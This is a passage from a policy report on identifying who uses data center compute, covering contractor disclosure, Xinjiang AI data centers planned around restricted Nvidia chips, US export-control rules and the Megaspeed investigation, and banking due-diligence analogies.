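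Subcontracting creates a different problem. Quanta plans to use several of its own operating companies on the project, and they may hire other firms. An electrician working on one substation may know the project only by a code name and could only refer the question to the firm that hired him. It would be better to ask the company that signed with the owner, because it is best placed to know the project's purpose. To cover equipment that subcontractors buy, its contracts would need a flow-down clause, which obliges a buyer to impose the same duty on its own customers or subcontractors. The subcontractors could then report what they had bought, and the lead contractor could say what it was for.

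A contractor's answer will be less precise when one owner supplies several data center companies. In April 2026, NiSource announced that GenCo had a second large customer, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. GenCo will supply it from a pool of generating equipment for large customers, supplemented by market purchases. NiSource expected the pool to total about 340 megawatts. A contractor that built a battery for this pool could name the pool's customers at the time, but not say which of them would use the battery's power.

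A rule would also have to say whether a contractor must report because it bought the equipment or because it is building the plant. At Maple Creek, where the owner made the agreement with GE Vernova, a duty tied to the purchase would not cover Bechtel. If GenCo bought the Wheatfield turbines itself, the same duty would not cover Zachry and Quanta, even though they are building the plant and will help start it up.

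## When the buyer and its suppliers are outside the rule: data centers in Xinjiang

The United States can order a utility or contractor to disclose who will use a data center in Indiana, but it has no such power over companies in Xinjiang, a region of northwest China where local officials have approved dozens of AI data centers. The buyers there are Chinese, and the makers of the power equipment very probably are too, so a reporting duty on Western manufacturers would cover neither.

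### The plans Bloomberg found

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* reported that Chinese companies aimed to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. The article draws on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) puts the number of projects at 39 and says local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved them all in the last three months of 2024.

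The plans specified Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Selling these to China required a US license, and the US government had not granted any. The documents contained no explanation of how the companies would get the chips. About 70% of the computing was to go into one compound near Yiwu, a town by the Gobi Desert, according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *Bloomberg*. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts that share at around 80,500 chips. At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, the compound would need about 80 megawatts, far less than the 1.2 gigawatts planned for Abilene.

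Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. People familiar with US investigations had not heard of the Xinjiang projects and knew of no smuggling network able to deliver that many chips to one place. According to Tom's Hardware, two senior Biden administration officials thought there were about 25,000 banned chips in all of China. But by June 2025, at least seven of the projects had moved beyond approval and were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services.

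The compute users were just as hard to establish. Bloomberg contacted eight data center operators in Yiwu, and none gave an interview. It wrote that the compound could train models "like those of" DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, a comparison that does not identify DeepSeek as a user. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* summarized the article as saying that the operators intended to train models for DeepSeek itself. Anyone who compiled a list of AI sites from that summary would have recorded DeepSeek as a compute user based only on Bloomberg's comparison.

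### What an energy company's name reveals

One of the larger projects belongs to Nyocor, a company that builds solar and wind power stations. It planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s and lease the first 250 servers to Infinigence AI, which wants to make computing as widely available as water or electricity. That suggests Infinigence would resell the computing, as Oracle does in Abilene, and that the users would be among its customers.

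Nyocor had announced what is probably the same project in October 2024. Tang reported in *Nyocor to Spend USD64 Million on AI Computing Power Center* that the company would build a 5,000-petaflop center in the city of Changji and pay about $212,000 more for 15% of the company that would operate it. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second, roughly what one H100 can do in a number format common in AI training, so the capacity matches. The $64 million budget fits less well, because it allows about $100,000 per server, less than half the usual price of an eight-chip H100 server. Nyocor may have expected to raise more money later, or it may have hoped to use H100s without having a firm plan to do so.

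Outsiders know the data center's location, cost, capacity and timetable because Nyocor's shares trade in Shanghai and it announced the investment to shareholders. Nyocor also said that for every 500 petaflops it built, local policy would let it build a 400-megawatt solar or wind station and sell the electricity to the grid, which gives an energy company a reason to want a data center. At full size, the center's chips would need about 5 megawatts, and the center would entitle Nyocor to build 4,000 megawatts of solar or wind. Its existing stations totaled 6,448 megawatts.

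The computing was to bring in at most 100 million yuan a year for six years, before electricity and staff costs, on an investment of 452 million yuan. The power stations may therefore have been worth more to Nyocor than the computing. Other local incentives in Xinjiang included subsidies and discounted electricity, so some of the 39 plans may describe data centers that would qualify for support rather than ones that customers had asked for.

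An equipment maker would learn very little from Nyocor's name. When Crusoe orders turbines, the supplier can at least infer that they are for AI data centers. A transformer maker selling to Nyocor would assume the order was for the company's usual solar and wind projects, and would usually be right. Even the power stations that Nyocor built as a reward for the computing center would supply the grid rather than the center's chips.

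Energy companies other than Nyocor are also in this business. AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* reports that China requires data centers to draw 80% of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade. This requirement favors owners with solar and wind farms. In August 2026, the energy technology company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes the campus as running on a proprietary power system. If Envision makes part of that system itself, there may be no outside sale of that equipment to report.

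### Which chips arrived, and who uses them

Some of the computing capacity in Xinjiang was running by 2026, but it is unclear how much of it came from the 39 projects. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) described a cluster in Hami, the district around Yiwu, with hundreds of servers running in one room. In June, ECNS's *Xinjiang harnesses green energy strengths to build new computing power hub* (2026) reported that a computing center was operating in Changji, the city Nyocor had chosen, but did not mention Nyocor.

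Neither article says that the sites have banned Nvidia chips. Xinhua writes that chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers are used at scale across the northwest. This is weak evidence, since a state news agency would have little reason to disclose smuggled hardware. Some of the plans did include Chinese chips from the start, however. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* describes a project in Burqin county, in northern Xinjiang, with 1,000 servers using domestic chips and 100 using Nvidia's. A June 2025 tender from Urumqi Jiangsuan, for a hub in Xinjiang, combined more than 8,000 H200s with 4,500 Huawei servers.

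The rental market also suggests that very large H100 clusters are scarce in China. In July 2026, two buyers were each looking for 128 H100 servers, or 1,024 chips. A computing provider told the trade publication SMM that no single supplier could deliver that many in one cluster (*Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity*, 2026). A compound with 80,000 chips might have been able to supply them, unless its owners had already leased them all or preferred not to advertise.

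Officials in Xinjiang say the data centers are meant to sell computing to the rest of China and to Central Asia. The available information about customers is consistent with that, but it mostly identifies them only by type. Xinhua lists telecom companies, cloud providers and technology firms as customers in Hami. The one user it names, the photo app Meitu, uses a data center in Gansu province, not Xinjiang. The head of another Xinjiang computing center said it planned to monitor oil pipelines between China and Kazakhstan.

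Government contracts provide better evidence of actual use, and they point to state agencies. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organization C4ADS, examined the Xinjiang branch of China Telecom, which runs at least four data centers in the region. The branch has contracts with the statistics, education and medical insurance services of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organization that governs parts of the region and is under US sanctions. These contracts cover ordinary servers and equipment rooms, and they do not show that the same agencies will use the 39 projects. The American technology Kondi identified in the documents was below the export thresholds.

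### Chinese transformers and the missing record

The makers of the transformers and switchgear at the Xinjiang sites do not appear to have been named publicly, but they are very likely Chinese. China has about 60% of the world's transformer production capacity, a figure that *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026) attributes to the International Energy Agency. *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026) reports an industry association's estimate of more than half. The country has about 3,000 manufacturers, according to *Chinese Power Equipment Gains Global Traction* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), so a project in Yiwu has no obvious need to import a transformer. These figures do not cover switchgear.

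Foreign companies also make transformers in China. Yicai's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* mentions that Japan's Hitachi has factories there, so a Xinjiang data center could have a Hitachi transformer. A foreign government might then try to get the sales record through the parent company, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without permission. Turbine makers' records would not help at Yiwu either, since it is to run mainly on wind, solar and coal.

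A KYC duty produces a record only when a company subject to it makes a sale. If a Chinese owner buys from a Chinese factory, American and European manufacturers have nothing to report, however strict their rules are. A regulator could not tell from their reports whether anyone had built a data center in Yiwu. The reports would therefore be least useful for finding undeclared sites, which is the main reason for monitoring purchases.

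The gap would extend beyond China. Chinese transformer exports rose nearly 36% in 2025, to 64.6 billion yuan, and Caixin Global's *China's Power Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) lists the United States as a source of new orders. A data center elsewhere in Asia could buy Chinese transformers without appearing in a Western supplier's records. China could impose an obligation on its own manufacturers, perhaps under an international agreement, but it would have to supervise far more companies than there are makers of large gas turbines.

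### Ignorance, confidentiality and collusion

The eight operators in Yiwu who gave no interviews may not have known who would use the computing, may have promised not to tell, or may have been hiding it. These possibilities look the same to a reporter or a supplier, but they call for different remedies.

An intermediary that doesn't know who will use the computing can often find out. Nyocor could answer a simple questionnaire by saying that it was leasing servers to Infinigence, without knowing who Infinigence's customers were. A stricter questionnaire would require Nyocor to say whether its tenant runs its own models or resells computing, and to ask Infinigence the same question. That should yield more names if there are users to name, which was probably not the case for OnePWR's generators in 2024.

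Asking more questions won't help a supplier if the intermediary has agreed to keep its client's identity confidential. In July 2026, the Chinese company Hec Technology announced a computing contract worth up to 15 billion yuan with "a new corporate client", according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026). Hec's computing unit will buy and install servers to that client's technical specifications, so it must know who the client is. A transformer maker that asked Hec for more detail would probably get the same description.

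Legal compulsion can override such a promise, as it probably could with the Indiana contractors. Chinese regulators already question companies in this business. When Hongjing Technology wanted to issue new shares, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange asked about its move from smart-city projects into computing services, which had grown from 15% of its revenue in 2023 to 91% in the first half of 2025. According to the published reply, 华兴会计师事务所's *关于宏景科技股份有限公司申请向特定对象发行股票的审核问询函的回复* (2025), Hongjing either leases its own servers directly to customers or rents servers from others and subleases them. An exchange asks such questions to protect investors, but a regulator with similar powers could ask for the customers' names in confidence. American regulators could not compel Hongjing or Hec to answer.

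An intermediary that is helping to hide the user can pass a questionnaire by naming a plausible company and attaching a lease. It may even pass more smoothly than an honest developer who writes "tenant not yet signed". A legal order makes lying riskier, but the intermediary may just support the same lie with better documents. Chip smugglers already work through intermediary purchasers, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes restricted chips hidden in large orders for many products. Catching a false answer takes evidence that the intermediary doesn't control, such as a site inspection, a payment record or an employee willing to talk.

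Governments can also conceal a customer's identity. China Telecom's Xinjiang branch serves a customer that appears in records only as "A Unit", a label Chinese authorities generally use for military or intelligence agencies. The branch presumably knows who the customer is, but no foreign court could make it tell, and the Chinese government has no need to ask.

Bloomberg's documents show that the companies named banned chips in filings to Chinese authorities, which had no reason to enforce American export rules. The documents do not show that anyone disguised who would use the computing. A company that answers Chinese officials fully might still tell American officials nothing, so an intermediary's cooperation depends partly on who is asking.

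### Why the documents were public

Bloomberg learned of these projects from approvals, tenders and company filings, not from disclosures by equipment suppliers. Reuters later reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers, and Kondi searched about 420,000 projects approved in Xinjiang for mentions of data centers. People in China had published all these documents for ordinary administrative or commercial reasons, which largely determined whether the documents named the user of the computing.

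| Document | Why it was public | Is the compute user named? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nyocor's investment announcement, October 2024 | Disclosure to shareholders | No |
| Urumqi Jiangsuan's tender, June 2025 | The buyer wanted bids | Apparently not |
| Air Force Medical University's tender, August 2025 | The buyer wanted bids | Yes, the university |
| Shenzhen research institute's rental contract, 2025 | The institute published it | Yes, the institute |
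| Hec Technology's computing contract, July 2026 | Disclosure to shareholders | No |

Public institutions are the easiest to identify because they often buy computing for themselves. Reuters reported that the Air Force Medical University asked for eight H200s to train a language model for medical research, so one document gave the buyer, the user and the purpose. *人工智能算力技术服务合同*, a contract for one month of rented computing, lists both the seller and the buyer, the Shenzhen institute 中国科学院深圳先进技术研究院.

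Filings by listed companies reveal more about owners than users. One by the auditors 中审亚太会计师事务所 (2024) sets out who controls a computing project in the Xinjiang city of Karamay. The listed company Aoruide and a local cloud company each choose two of the four directors. The filing is very useful for tracing ownership, but it does not identify the customers.

A private AI developer that buys privately may publish nothing. Bloomberg learned of DeepSeek's plan for a site in Ulanqab from people it spoke to, and a job advertisement for a data center engineer in the city also suggested such a plan. Both sources identify a likely compute user more directly than Nyocor's detailed announcement does.

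Local records continued to appear after Bloomberg's article showed Chinese buyers that foreigners were reading them. The Air Force Medical University issued its tender a month later, and C4ADS found restricted chips in procurement contracts up to January 2026. But nothing obliges local governments to keep publishing for foreigners' benefit, and a buyer can leave the chip model out of a public tender. Large data center projects also now need the central government's permission before construction, according to Inc. Russia, which relays research by BloombergNEF. This may produce better records of who plans to build what, but the central government will decide whether to make them public.

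## What US chip export rules ask of sellers and intermediaries

The Xinjiang plans called for Nvidia chips that nobody could legally ship to China without a US license. The license requirement comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Sellers have had to apply these rules for decades to customers who buy for someone else, so their experience gives some idea of how much a seller can find out about who will use the goods.

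The EAR are meant to keep goods away from forbidden users, which is a narrower aim than identifying who uses the computing. A seller can often comply by ruling out forbidden users, without learning who the permitted user is.

### Purchaser, consignees and end user

An exporter that applies for a license may have to name several parties. BIS defines four that matter here:

- The purchaser is the person abroad who agrees to buy an item for delivery to the ultimate consignee.
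- The intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, that takes possession of the goods in order to deliver them.
- The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives the goods.
- The end user is the person abroad who receives the goods and ultimately uses them. It may also be the purchaser or the ultimate consignee, but not a forwarder.

The application form has separate boxes for the purchaser and the intermediate consignee, according to a copy of its instructions on CustomsMobile.

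Suppose the Abilene campus were in Malaysia and Oracle ordered its servers from an American company. Oracle would be the purchaser and the ultimate consignee, and the freight company would be the intermediate consignee. OpenAI would use the computing but never receive a server, so Oracle would probably count as the end user too. The exporter could fill in the form correctly without mentioning OpenAI. BIS last amended these definitions in 2008, when renting computing over the internet was still new.

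Even under the older meaning of "use", a seller that asks who the users are may not get an answer. The US Census Bureau, which collects export data, describes a foreign reseller that won't tell an American seller who its customers are, for competitive reasons. The seller shows due diligence by asking for the users' names and addresses, but the Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) acknowledges that the reseller may still refuse. Crusoe would have much the same reasons to keep a tenant's name from a turbine maker.

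### When a seller has to ask

Under BIS's know-your-customer guidance (*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*), an exporter that notices nothing abnormal can usually rely on the customer's statements and has no general duty to verify them.

A seller that sees a red flag must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, and reconsider the sale in light of the answers. If the answers explain the suspicious circumstance, the sale can go ahead. If they don't, the seller should withdraw or submit what it knows to BIS, for example in a license application. A seller that ships anyway may be liable for knowingly taking part in a violation.

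A seller can't protect itself by avoiding information, a practice BIS calls "self-blinding". BIS's example is a company that has its sales staff discourage customers from discussing the end use. A company can also be liable for what its employees know, even if a salesperson learns about a hidden user and tells no one.

Under these rules, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Its *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that BIS reached a settlement with an exporter on that basis in July 2025, with a penalty of $140 million. The firm also warns that a customer's signed statement about the end use may not be enough to overcome a red flag.

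Many of BIS's examples concern a mismatch between the buyer and the product, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. In another example, closer to the purchases in this report, a distributor with no factory orders chipmaking equipment, and the ultimate owner or user is uncertain. Suppliers normally customize such equipment for the user or install it themselves, so it's odd for a supplier not to know who the user is.

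A turbine is similar in some ways. The manufacturer adapts it to the site and may help install it, so it would be strange if the manufacturer didn't know where the turbine was going shortly before shipping it. But turbine makers often don't know who a data center's tenant is, for ordinary commercial reasons. Treating an unknown compute user as a red flag would therefore flag many honest purchases, but otherwise suppliers would have no reason to ask who the user is. A government that wanted turbine makers to ask would need to require it outright, rather than rely on suspicious circumstances to prompt the question.

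### The data center's site, power and headquarters

In May 2025, BIS published 11 further red flags for advanced chips and the servers that contain them, in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Several concern data centers:

- The seller doesn't know where the customer will take delivery of the chips or install them.
- The seller can't tell whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or the customer won't say.
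- The data center can't affirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A customer that rents out computing can't affirm that none of its users have their headquarters in China.

BIS also recommends that sellers get a certificate from the customer. A customer that isn't the end user should name any end user it knows of, and one that plans to resell the chips should name the next buyer. The customer should also promise to follow the EAR and accept a flow-down clause, which extends obligations to its own customers. BIS suggests getting a written statement about the data center's infrastructure, preferably backed by a site visit or an independent audit. Sites of 10 megawatts or more deserve extra scrutiny because they may have enough computing to train AI models for companies in countries of concern.

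This is mostly advice rather than law, although a seller that ignores a red flag may find it hard to deny knowledge later. It also shows the limits of asking about users, because a cloud company can affirm that none of its users are Chinese without naming any of them. That would give BIS some assurance that the chips had no Chinese users, but a regulator that wanted to know who the users were would have to ask the company to identify them.

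Equipment suppliers' records could also help check for the red flag about power. A company that orders thousands of chips for a site with no large transformers probably doesn't intend to run them there. A transformer maker couldn't identify the tenant, but it could help confirm that the site on a chip order exists and has the right equipment. Asking suppliers for this might be easier to justify than asking them to name a company they have never dealt with.

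Transformers at a site don't prove that the chips are there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar and Grunewald (2026), describes a 2026 US indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. The site's transformers would have looked the same either way. Electricity meter readings might have exposed the scheme, because servers that don't work use no power, but the meter belongs to the utility or the site, not to the transformer maker.

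### Megaspeed's disputed users

Megaspeed International is a data center company based in Singapore, with facilities in Malaysia. US authorities are investigating whether it was involved in diverting Nvidia chips to users who were not allowed to have them.

The Commerce and Justice departments gave a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement in November 2026, as reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, it made an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

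Late in November 2026, Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers need a license to send these companies items covered by US export controls, and Commerce will refuse applications by default. Commerce cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorized users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). A company can be listed because of this risk without a finding that it diverted anything.

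Megaspeed said that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate internally, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The joint statement referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

Much of the press coverage concerned allegations about a former Megaspeed executive, including personal ties to Nvidia's chief executive and suspected links to Chinese intelligence. NPR had not verified these allegations, and they don't show who used Megaspeed's computing. MeriTalk, citing CNN, reported that investigators had not reached a conclusion about the intelligence links.

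In a letter, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. She cited reports that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. MeriTalk, which reported on the letter, does not say that those data centers belonged to Megaspeed.

The suspicion could have arisen because someone moved chips to China, which would have required a license, or because the chips stayed in Southeast Asia while Chinese companies rented them over the internet. As of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the EAR did not directly regulate cloud access, although some support for military-intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction did need a license. A seller could therefore have correctly recorded Megaspeed as purchaser, consignee and end user while a Chinese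 company was legally using the chips.

Nobody seems to dispute Megaspeed's identity as a customer, so a simple KYC duty would not have settled the case. The government also asked Nvidia about "direct or indirect sales", which suggests it thought some chips might have reached Megaspeed through other companies. Indirect sales would not be unusual, since Avellar and Grunewald describe a trade in which some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server makers and some from a large, scattered network of resellers. Nvidia is generally not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert them.

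The timing suggests that the investigation did more than routine checks to stop the sales. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after the request for its records, according to the government's timeline. However, the public record does not show what Nvidia had already asked Megaspeed or whether Nvidia had doubts of its own. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, so other suppliers searching the list in the meantime would not have found the company.

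### Vetting an intermediary in advance

The government has also tried vetting companies in the middle of the supply chain, so that less depends on checking each sale. It has designed such schemes for chip factories, data centers and cloud companies.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and packagers, which assemble and test the finished chips. Under a program for validated end users, BIS vetted foreign data centers in advance so that suppliers could ship chips to approved ones without a separate license for each shipment. In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same.

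| | Foundry rule | Validated data centers | Cloud proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies under review | Chip designers and packagers | Operators of foreign data centers | Foreign customers, including those of foreign resellers |
| Information for the government | Applications for approval, and quarterly foundry reports on some designers | Applications, then reports twice a year | Yearly certifications of customer checks, and reports on some large AI training runs |
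| Consequence of failure | BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled one | Suppliers need individual licenses | The customer may lose its account, and the reseller its supply |
| Status in December 2026 | In force and stricter since November 19 | Abolished on November 19 | Apparently never made final |

#### The foundry rule

An ordinary seller can go ahead with a sale if it has no red flag. Under the foundry rule, however, certain advanced chips are presumed to be controlled data center chips, and a foundry must treat them that way unless it can show that the presumption has been overcome. When BIS (2026) restated the rule in April, there were three ways to overcome it: through a designer that BIS had approved, through a packager that BIS had approved, or through a designer that met the rule's criteria for an "authorized" one. Companies must apply to be on BIS's approved lists.

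Foundries can also check some of what a customer tells them. One of BIS's red flags concerns chips that will contain high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, for customers based in certain countries. Without relying on the customer's honesty, a foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process, or count more precisely from the design file.

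BIS tightened the rule on November 19, 2026. It removed two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers located or headquartered in several groups of countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Advanced data center chips now need a license for any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. This also affects some designers in friendly countries. An Israeli company, for example, can't qualify as authorized and needs individual approval, according to law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

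Under the rule, BIS learns more about who designs a chip than about who will use it. The designer may sell the chip to a server maker, which may sell the server to a cloud company. A similar presumption for turbines could be that every large order is AI-related unless the buyer shows otherwise. That would help sort GE Vernova's orders by purpose, but a developer could accept the AI label without knowing who its tenant would be.

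#### Validated data centers

The program for data centers vetted a company much closer to the compute user. An approved operator had to keep an inventory of its chips and report to BIS twice a year, so BIS could follow the chips after delivery. Foreign data centers had a reason to cooperate because approval made it easier to buy chips. Transformer buyers would get no comparable benefit from cooperating unless a government first required permission for the purchase.

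The program ended when BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration framework for controlling chip exports worldwide. BIS kept its general program for validated end users. It also still uses prior approval in a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which, according to Holland & Knight, exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies.

#### The cloud proposal

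The 2024 cloud proposal came closest to identifying the compute user. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and stop supplying any reseller that didn't. If an American cloud company sold computing to a reseller in Singapore, which sold it to an AI company in another country, the reseller would have had to identify the AI company, and Commerce could have asked to see how the reseller carried out its checks.

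The proposal would still have left large gaps. It covered only foreign customers of American cloud companies, so it would not have identified an American AI company using computing in Texas, or anyone using their own chips. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that a customer turned away by one provider could also split its work among several others.

The proposal's status is uncertain. Part of its legal basis was Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not necessarily end the proposal, which also relied on a 2021 order, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. Ansari considers the 2023 order a precedent that showed reporting by cloud providers to be workable. That claim seems too strong for the customer checks, because cloud companies never had to carry them out under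 a final rule.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's rule of November 19, 2026, partly creates a duty to look past the direct customer to the end user, but places it on those who supply chips to foreign data centers. These suppliers need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than a certain amount of computing, directly or through an intermediary, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country on BIS's list. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

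The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines how many operations a chip can perform each second with how many bits each operation uses. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, and they would need less than a megawatt of power. One of Crusoe's 34-megawatt GE turbines could power more than 40 groups of that size, and the turbine's sales record would not show whether a restricted company was renting one of those groups.

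The National Law Review reports that BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain and keep records of the data center's customer checks, including whether Chinese or other restricted companies own or control those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag to resolve before it ships, so it can't simply say that it didn't know who the users were. The rule gives the data center a commercial reason to look into its customers.

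The rule accounts for changes in users after delivery. A supplier that ships chips without a license must warn the data center that it will need BIS's permission if it later starts providing restricted access. Data centers that were already providing such access have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. By contrast, when Microsoft took over buildings in Abilene planned for Oracle and OpenAI, no one had to tell the turbine makers.

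The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can avoid the requirement if BIS receives monthly reports. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination and the quantity of chips. Turbine makers don't have to report this much detail about the purchases described so far. But a report could still omit the company renting the computing if BIS treats the cloud company as the end user, as it might in the Malaysian example above.

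Company ownership won't always show who will use the computing. Another BIS rule, the Affiliates Rule, would extend certain restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by companies on its lists. BIS has suspended it until January 10, 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The rule is based on ownership rather than control and excludes American companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026). A 50% test would also have been a poor way to identify Hyperion's user, because Meta remained the tenant after giving up majority ownership.

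### Withholding a chip and selling a transformer

These duties matter because BIS can block a chip export or attach conditions to it. In January 2026, BIS moved some chip exports to China to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to Morgan Lewis, one condition for a license is that recipients vet their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. If the brief summary in PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* is right, exporters must also give BIS lists of intended remote users from China and seven other places. Such a list would come much closer to identifying who uses the computing than anything a turbine maker normally collects.

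BIS's control also continues after the sale, because a change of end user or end use inside a foreign country can count as a new transfer that needs BIS's permission. If OnePWR's generators had been controlled chips in Malaysia, Anthropic's purchase might have required a license, whatever OnePWR's contract with Caterpillar said about assignment.

Export law can also affect power equipment if the buyer is on the Entity List. An American company would now probably need a license to send even an ordinary transformer to Megaspeed in Malaysia. But the supplier has to recognize the buyer's name. If a developer bought the transformer and leased the building to Megaspeed, the supplier might see no reason to ask questions. A factory outside the United States could also supply a transformer that American export rules did not cover.

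Sources disagree about how much Megaspeed's listing adds, even for chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that it will have almost no effect on the company's access to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because Commerce left out a special provision for foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. On that view, the listing matters because it replaces an ordinary license review with one that starts from a presumption of denial. No country has an equivalent worldwide rule for transformers.

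BIS defines the purchaser and the end user as persons abroad. When GE Vernova sells turbines to Crusoe for a site in Texas, neither company fits those definitions, and the sale needs no BIS license because it is not an export. The same is true of a domestic transformer sale to Entergy, even if everyone involved knows that the transformer is for Meta.

The US government has much more power over chips shipped to a country such as Malaysia than over chips installed in the United States. BIS's 2025 guidance asks sellers to look into domestic customers, because an American buyer might send the chips abroad. But an American cloud company doesn't need an export license to install Nvidia chips in Texas and rent them to another American company, and neither the red flags nor the rule on remote access would require it to report that company's name.

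A turbine maker can still refuse to sell, and a customer facing a queue of several years would have good reason to answer its questions. But this leverage is commercial, not legal. Unless a law covered all manufacturers, a customer that didn't want to name its tenant could look for a manufacturer that didn't ask.

A licensing system also needs people to run it, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. They doubt that the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would fully solve the problem, so they favor checks that private companies can carry out. But they rate even enhanced customer checks by exporters as only moderately effective, and useful before a sale rather than for monitoring afterward. BIS already asks banks to look at their customers' customers in some cases, and banks, unlike most turbine makers, keep seeing payments for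 as long as the relationship lasts.

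## How banks and drug manufacturers handle customers who act for others

Banks and drug manufacturers, like turbine makers, often sell to customers who are acting for someone else. When one bank serves another, international guidance lets it rely on the second bank to check most of the second bank's customers. But the US government got one large opioid manufacturer, Mallinckrodt, to examine who its distributors were selling to, because the company already had records of those sales.

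### One bank's customers in another bank's account

Suppose a coffee exporter in Nairobi sells beans to an American roaster for dollars. The exporter's bank has no branch in the United States, so it keeps an account at a bank in New York, which receives the roaster's payment. Bankers call this correspondent banking, and the largest international banks do it for thousands of other banks. The New York bank handles the exporter's money without dealing with the exporter, so a money launderer who fools the Nairobi bank can also reach the American financial system.

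The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), the New York bank has to check the Nairobi bank but not the exporter. The guidance explains standards that FATF expects countries to put into their own laws, but it is not itself binding.

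The New York bank must verify the Nairobi bank's identity from independent sources, find out who owns and controls it, and make sure it is not a shell bank, meaning one with no real presence in its home country and no supervised parent. It should learn what kinds of customers will use the account and how much money they will probably move. It should also check how well the authorities supervise the Nairobi bank, whether they have investigated it, and whether an independent auditor reviews its controls against money laundering. If the risk is high, the New York bank may interview the Nairobi bank's compliance officers or visit. A senior manager must approve the relationship.

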